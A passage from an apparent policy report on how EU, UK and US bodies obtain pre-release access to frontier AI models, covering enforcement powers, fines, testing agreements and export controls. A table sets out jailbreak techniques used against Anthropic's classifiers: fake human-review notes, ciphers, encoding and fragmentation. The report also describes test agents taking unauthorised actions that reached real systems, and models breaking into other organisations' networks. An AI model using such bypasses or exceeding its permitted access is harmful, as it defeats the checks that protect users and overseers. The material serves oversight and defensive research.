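- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running
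- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

This access goes well beyond what an ordinary user gets. For example, testers who have the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous questions, then see how well it answers them. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't delay the tests.

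The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could learn from the logs which questions the Office asks and prepare its next model for them.

When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It also looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties count against an expert's independence, but the regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have them. The Commission therefore has some room to hire people who have worked for developers and may know the most about testing advanced models. A provider can object to an expert, giving reasons.

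The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* says these access rules took effect on 10 August. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, advises it on testing.

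Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. The express power to do so is in Article 75a, which covers AI systems. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar power for models, though this matters less for a company that also sells a chatbot built on its own model, since the chatbot is an AI system. During an inspection under Article 75a, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, seal rooms and ask employees for explanations. They cannot inspect a laboratory outside the EU, such as one in California.

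### Corrective measures and fines

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell a provider to meet its basic duties on documentation and copyright, or to appoint a representative in the EU. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Its most drastic power is to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The article doesn't require an evaluation to have raised such a concern first, only that the measure meet the general condition of being necessary and appropriate.

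A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If it promises to delay a feature until its safeguards improve, for example, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. If the company breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one, and it can act before opening proceedings for a fine.

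A model provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, and one with €20 billion up to €600 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

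The penalty table in *EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, shows that the fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover mentioned in some press coverage are for prohibited practices, such as AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. A provider that fails to assess its model's risks does not face these fines.

Christoph instead understates the maximum fine for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model, giving it as 1% or €7.5 million. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% or €15 million for both. The lower figures match the fines for giving authorities false information about AI systems.

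Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting evidence. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the full versions. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

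The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years. If an infringement ended in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. A request for information in February 2030 would extend this to February 2035, and further steps could extend it to March 2037.

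### Experts, whistleblowers and complaints

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model's systemic risk, which gives the Office a reason to test the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company when the panel needs it for its work. The panel has to justify the request, and the AI Office assesses it, according to Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*. The Commission may refuse, so the panel cannot compel a company to answer.

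Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its filings. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can answer officials' follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For example, an engineer could tell the Office that a company left a failed test out of its Model Report, and the Office could then request the results.

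The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. They can complain if they believe the model's provider has broken its duties, for example by not telling them about the model's limitations. They must identify themselves and give reasons, and may attach evidence. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before closing the case without a fine.

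These companies depend on the model they would be complaining about, so they may be reluctant to sign a complaint. But they also use it daily and may notice faults that the Office would miss.

A third form, the general complaints tool, is open to anyone but covers only AI systems, not the duties of model providers. If a novelist suspects that a company trained a model on pirated copies of her books, she therefore has no dedicated form for complaining about the missing training summary, unless she also works with the company or builds products on its model. She can still write to the Office, but the Act does not give her a right to complain like the one downstream companies have.

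### Firm enforcement or dialogue first

Campaigners want the Office to use its stronger powers soon. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Commission to follow its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports their argument that capable models had attacked European IT systems while the Act's most demanding duties still rested on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about a model's computing power use and test scores.

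After the first autonomous intrusion by a model, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, also complained that Europe's response "has been silence", Soares reports. The European Data Protection Board and the Agency for Fundamental Rights, both EU bodies, have called for strong enforcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

The reasons for starting with dialogue are largely practical. A company may explain an unfinished test more freely in a conversation than in a reply that could lead to a fine. Dialogue also suits an authority with about 40 safety staff, because officials can settle minor problems without preparing a case that would stand up in court. Formal powers may still be disruptive when the Office uses them. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year,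 and that having to stop using a system until it complied could hurt a company more than a fine.

Many of the companies that received requests about training data in August had never joined a dialogue with officials, and the duty to publish summaries had by then been in force for a year. Dialogue cannot improve the practices of a company that does not take part. When companies do take part, the case for escalating is weaker and depends on whether officials get answers they can check.

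The Commission's tone hardened after the intrusions. In September, etailment reported a spokesman as saying it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. But by late November, the only formal steps the Commission had made public were requests for information, and it had announced no order or fine against a model provider.

The US government's known objections are to foreign regulation in general, not to a particular request or evaluation under Articles 91 to 93. CAISI's June 2025 mandate to resist burdensome foreign rules predates the Office's enforcement powers by more than a year. The Trump administration has also resisted the EU's push for a global AI pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. A decision to withdraw an American model from the European market would test Washington's position much more directly.

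## What companies share voluntarily with the UK AI Security Institute

AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic have given it much of what the AI Office can now demand. AISI's testers have worked with models with their safeguards removed, unfinished versions of new defences, and the internal rules those defences enforce. The companies can also withhold a model, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

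### The agreements

AISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do and usually has no legal force.

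The companies' public statements describe cooperation but promise little. The entry on outside evaluation in Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* states that the company has worked with AISI, CAISI and the research organisation METR, but does not promise that AISI will receive the next model. OpenAI's account describes its work with AISI as ongoing but mentions no notice period or minimum testing time. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, referred in a September 2026 letter to "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", without saying which models they cover. Under this wording, a company could give AISI a model a few days before release, or not provide one at all, without breaking a public promise.

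### What the testers receive

Besides models with reduced safeguards, AISI needs access to the safeguards themselves, and as much information about their design as the developer will share, to measure how well they work.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025) describes what AISI received for its tests of two products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
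- "helpful-only" models, which answer requests that the public version refuses
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations
- the option of switching off particular defences, including the system that bans abusive accounts.

Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI similar access to its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards). According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received models at every level of protection, descriptions of the safeguards' architecture and records of known weaknesses. They also saw the classifiers' scores in real time, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that an attempt failed. If a score fell from, say, 0.95 to 0.70, a tester would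 know that the last change of wording had helped and could build on it.

These conditions are much easier than those a real attacker would face. OpenAI points out that a malicious user would find it far harder to trigger some of the failures AISI found. The tests are therefore good at finding flaws early, but the number of flaws they find overstates the danger from the public product.

Testing without safeguards also carries risk. In late July 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and some of those actions reached real people and systems, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By October, AISI had changed the security of its test environment and said that more work remained.

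### Safeguard tests with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work on many different forbidden requests. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

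OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its classifiers. It also used AISI's universal jailbreaks as a benchmark for improving its monitoring. OpenAI changed the product's configuration to fix one set of flaws that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. AISI could still find universal attacks towards the end, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while AISI was developing them. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

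Anthropic's account is more specific about the attacks on its classifiers.

| What the testers did | What Anthropic did in response |
|---|---|
| Added false notes claiming that a human had already reviewed the content | Patched the flaw |
| Encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection missed them | Restructured the safeguards |
| Disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
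| Split harmful text into harmless-looking fragments | Improved its filters |
| Built a system that refines attacks automatically | Began using the resulting jailbreak to improve its safeguards |

The restructuring was probably the most valuable change, because patching one encoded attack would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic doesn't attribute individual findings to AISI or CAISI, so it's unclear how much AISI contributed.

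Both accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the findings. Outsiders can't check how well the fixes worked. Still, the companies admitted specific flaws, which makes their accounts more credible than general praise for the partnership would be.

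### The Mythos evaluation, spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star, and published its findings six days later.

AISI first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

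Each challenge tests a narrow skill, whereas a real attack links many steps across several machines, so AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

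The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts at each, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 31% to 83% on The Last Ones and about 11% to 60% on Cooling Tower. The improvement on The Last Ones could therefore be partly luck, but solving Cooling Tower for the first time is stronger evidence of progress.

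Repeated access also lets AISI track how fast models improve. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend.

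The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In its account of the April tests, AISI mentions no change that Anthropic made as a result. The tests measured what the model could do, and they led AISI to advise potential victims to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

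### What becomes public

By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By then, its blog listed only two posts devoted to the pre-release evaluation of a named model, both from late 2024. They covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Developers include some other results in the safety documents they publish with their models, but they control the text of those documents.

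AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI also passes what it learns to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which use it to protect critical infrastructure (*Oral evidence*, 2026). A power company might therefore benefit from a test whose results the public never sees. There are good reasons to keep working attack methods secret, but they apply less to the names of the models AISI has tested.

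Members of Parliament have struggled to get even those names. In 2024 a Commons committee asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested, the results and any changes it had requested, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

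That September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had not confirmed a meeting request for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away, according to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*.

### Late, partial and missing access

Concerns about the institute's access to models arose soon after it was founded. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee cited reports in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, despite the companies' promises at Bletchley Park.

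More recently, AISI has often had too little time for testing. At the July 2026 hearing, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that AISI had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window had been shortened. He also said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration. A developer may keep adjusting its safeguards until release, in which case the public gets a version that AISI hasn't tested. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee further details of what he called a "pretty full set" of evaluations.

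Early access doesn't give AISI any say over the release either. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the House of Lords saying in June 2026 that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. Anthropic might have fixed the flaws or judged the remaining risk acceptable, but that decision was the company's to make. Narayan told MPs in July, "We cannot stop those models."

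A different complaint is about what AISI tests for. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). This is weak evidence against voluntary access, because most such social harms fall outside AISI's remit, and compulsory access for the same tests might not have prevented the images either.

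The clearest case of AISI lacking access to a model is Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director requested that US officials test new models first. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", while Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it a change. Both could be right if US officials had usually finished their tests before AISI began, so that the British never noticed the rule. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

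Britain recovered its access through diplomacy. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that, according to Narayan, officials negotiated with the US government and the companies for weeks, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Narayan was confident that AISI could test the latest generation, but warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

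### The promised bill

The government first promised a law while AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. In its reply to the science committee's report on AI governance, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But the stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a law could have secured the institute's existence and budget without giving it the power to demand models from companies.

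The government's promise to legislate weakened during 2025. On 8 July, when asked about mandatory testing, the minister Feryal Clark said the government "will bring forward AI legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ten days later, when asked about statutory powers for AISI, she didn't mention a bill and said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

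By July 2026 Narayan was presenting the lack of a law as a strength. He told MPs that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to the leading closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had gained this access through expertise. He added that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law. The AI Office's powers to demand access took effect less than four weeks later.

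Narayan didn't rule out legislation, and kept to this position in August after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to McCann's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* (2026), the rules could tighten if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. In September the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

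On 12 October the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government would "explore" strengthening the cyber bill and look at how to report near misses, which is more cautious than the press reports of planned amendments. The release includes no plan for compulsory testing.

Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and*. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access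 to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved somewhat closer to the committee's position, telling MPs that developers should have to be transparent about risks and report incidents, and that independent experts should assess how they manage those risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he offered companies AISI's help with evaluation and announced a cabinet committee on AI, but mentions no bill to make testing compulsory.

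### Candour or compulsion

The argument for voluntary access is that companies may share more with people who can't punish them. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI in response to its findings, and Anthropic kept a daily channel open during critical phases. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to make its engineers volunteer a weakness they suspect. Companies might also involve their lawyers earlier if a finding could delay a launch. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because the AI Office has not yet announced a compulsory evaluation to compare with AISI's work.

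Critics reply that goodwill is least reliable when a competitor is about to launch or a company expects bad results, because the company then has the most reason to shorten or refuse a test. Companies also apply different safety thresholds, and each judges for itself whether it has met them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as highly effective and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but warns that its reliance on early access has left it exposed.

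The Mythos 5.1 case is the critics' best-known example, yet a British law might not have changed the outcome. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so it had no British sales to lose. It would also have had to weigh a British demand against a request from its own government. Researchers from the Oxford Martin School told MPs in July that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

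A law would do more to address compressed testing and developers that sell in Britain but don't cooperate. It could set a minimum testing period and require a company to submit the final configuration of its safeguards. It would also have to define what a company must submit because, as eWeek points out, testing a model alone differs from testing an agent with tools, passwords and internet access.

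The committee's plan for a separate regulator partly addresses the worry about candour, since AISI could keep working with developers while another body issued orders. Their separation would depend on what AISI told the regulator. AISI already talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to UK Parliament, Narayan told its human rights committee that these contacts help Ofcom use its powers earlier. A company would want to know whether the regulator could learn about a weakness it had shown to AISI's testers, and Parliament would have to decide whether AISI could keep the weakness confidential if the company released the model without fixing it.

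## What companies give US federal evaluators before release

The United States required developers to report on unreleased models for about a year, which Britain has never done. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and what they found when testers attacked the model.

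The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, for instance by inspecting their books, to find weak points in the supply of things the country would need in a war. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that any part of the Act lets the government make a company hand over a model. The 2023 duty was narrower because it only required companies to report on their models.

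In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That week, Trump ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI ‘Action Plan’ Within 6 Months*. Federal evaluators now depend on agreements with companies for anything they receive before a release.

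### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not depend on Biden's order and remained in effect after it ended. They did not cover other leading developers or provide for telling the public about the tests, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

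CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the two partnerships "ongoing". On 5 May 2026, CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, although Meta and Nvidia also build advanced models and have no announced agreement.

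NIST's announcement included no notice period, minimum testing time or penalty for withholding a model. CAISI therefore depends on the companies' goodwill, much as the UK's AISI does.

The tests often use models with reduced safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join them and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This matters most for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where testers without access to classified information could not tell whether a model's answer was right, and the question itself might be classified. However, a company's engineers may lack the clearance to read the findings.

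PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* describes all of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 as pre-deployment. NIST's looser wording seems to include tests of models already on the market, so CAISI may have seen well under 40 models before release.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in a statement that the company tests its own models but values CAISI's "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). CAISI has about 30 staff, according to CNN. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI lacks the people and computing power for rigorous testing, and that the new partnerships could help by bringing in more resources.

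The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration could move or close it without asking Congress. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, to help manage the center, Reuters reported in October, citing The Information.

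The public has seen less of CAISI's work since the spring. The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website about a week later, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

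Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow it to keep the most sensitive results secret.

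### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order behind the pause was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities and creates the category "covered frontier model". Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of these capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides the work as follows.

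| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified tests and design the framework | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department (through NIST) |
| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA's director; others from the Department of War as appropriate |

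NIST, CAISI's parent, therefore has only a consulting role in the first task, and the order does not name it among those the NSA's director consults about the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI. According to CNN, some officials wanted the NSA to test models, while others argued that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

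Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. It can give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early to strengthen their defences.

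The order describes the second part as access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". Many news reports instead describe it as access for up to 30 days before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, 61 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government's access would begin on 2 October, a day after the banks'. The order's timing lets officials examine a model before any other outsider and influence who receives it next.

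Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the model for three days would still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The order does not specify how to count the period if a company skips the trusted partners and releases a model straight to the public.

Companies can decline to give access, but they cannot opt out of assessment. The NSA sets the threshold using classified tests, and the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said on X that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). In practice, the NSA would probably struggle to assess an unreleased model without its developer's help, so a company that withholds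 access might delay the label until release.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Companies that take part could face probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results. A government store of such details would also attract spies and hackers.

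### The bar on mandatory licensing

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the development or release of AI models. This addresses the fear that early access would become a permit system. Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have created such a system anyway, because it invokes no specific statute that would allow one.

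The promise in section 3(c) prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but it doesn't stop them from using other laws to restrict a model. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. It also says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue the government for breaking the promise.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

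Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so complicated to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

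American export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This theory is hard to apply to a chatbot, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, because users have only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the Bureau of Industry and Security takes the position that potential access does not count as a release. The Commerce Department could instead have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had already rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

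Both the reasons for the shutdown and its legal basis are unclear. The public learned only through the press that another private company had raised concerns about a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and been assured that it was safe. Cato reports that the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation.

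Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House, and the controls ended on 1 July, after 19 days. Fable returned with new safeguards and switched users to weaker models more often. The government therefore changed the product without publishing a finding that other developers could learn from.

The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that this dispute, more than fear of the model, explains the shutdown. The published facts are consistent with either a real security concern or a wish to punish the company.

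### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default".

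RANE describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It is therefore unclear whether officials chose the partners, approved them or just knew who they were.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google also let the government use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release that month. All of this happened before the agencies had finished the framework meant to govern such access.

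### The unpublished framework

The White House completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August, an official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Three days later it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. It had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order requires secrecy for the cyber tests but not for the framework. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

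Public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed people briefed at the meetings and quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of government would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, which would reduce the risk that the tested configuration differs from the one sold.

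The order's definition refers only to cyber capabilities, while the one in Axios's account refers to "national security risks", which could include help with biological or chemical weapons. If the account is accurate, the government may review more models than the order suggests. It is also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On the day companies learned of this, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion protects smaller developers from a process designed for the largest companies. But it also leaves out the models that would be most valuable to examine before release, because a developer cannot recall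 parameters once people have downloaded them.

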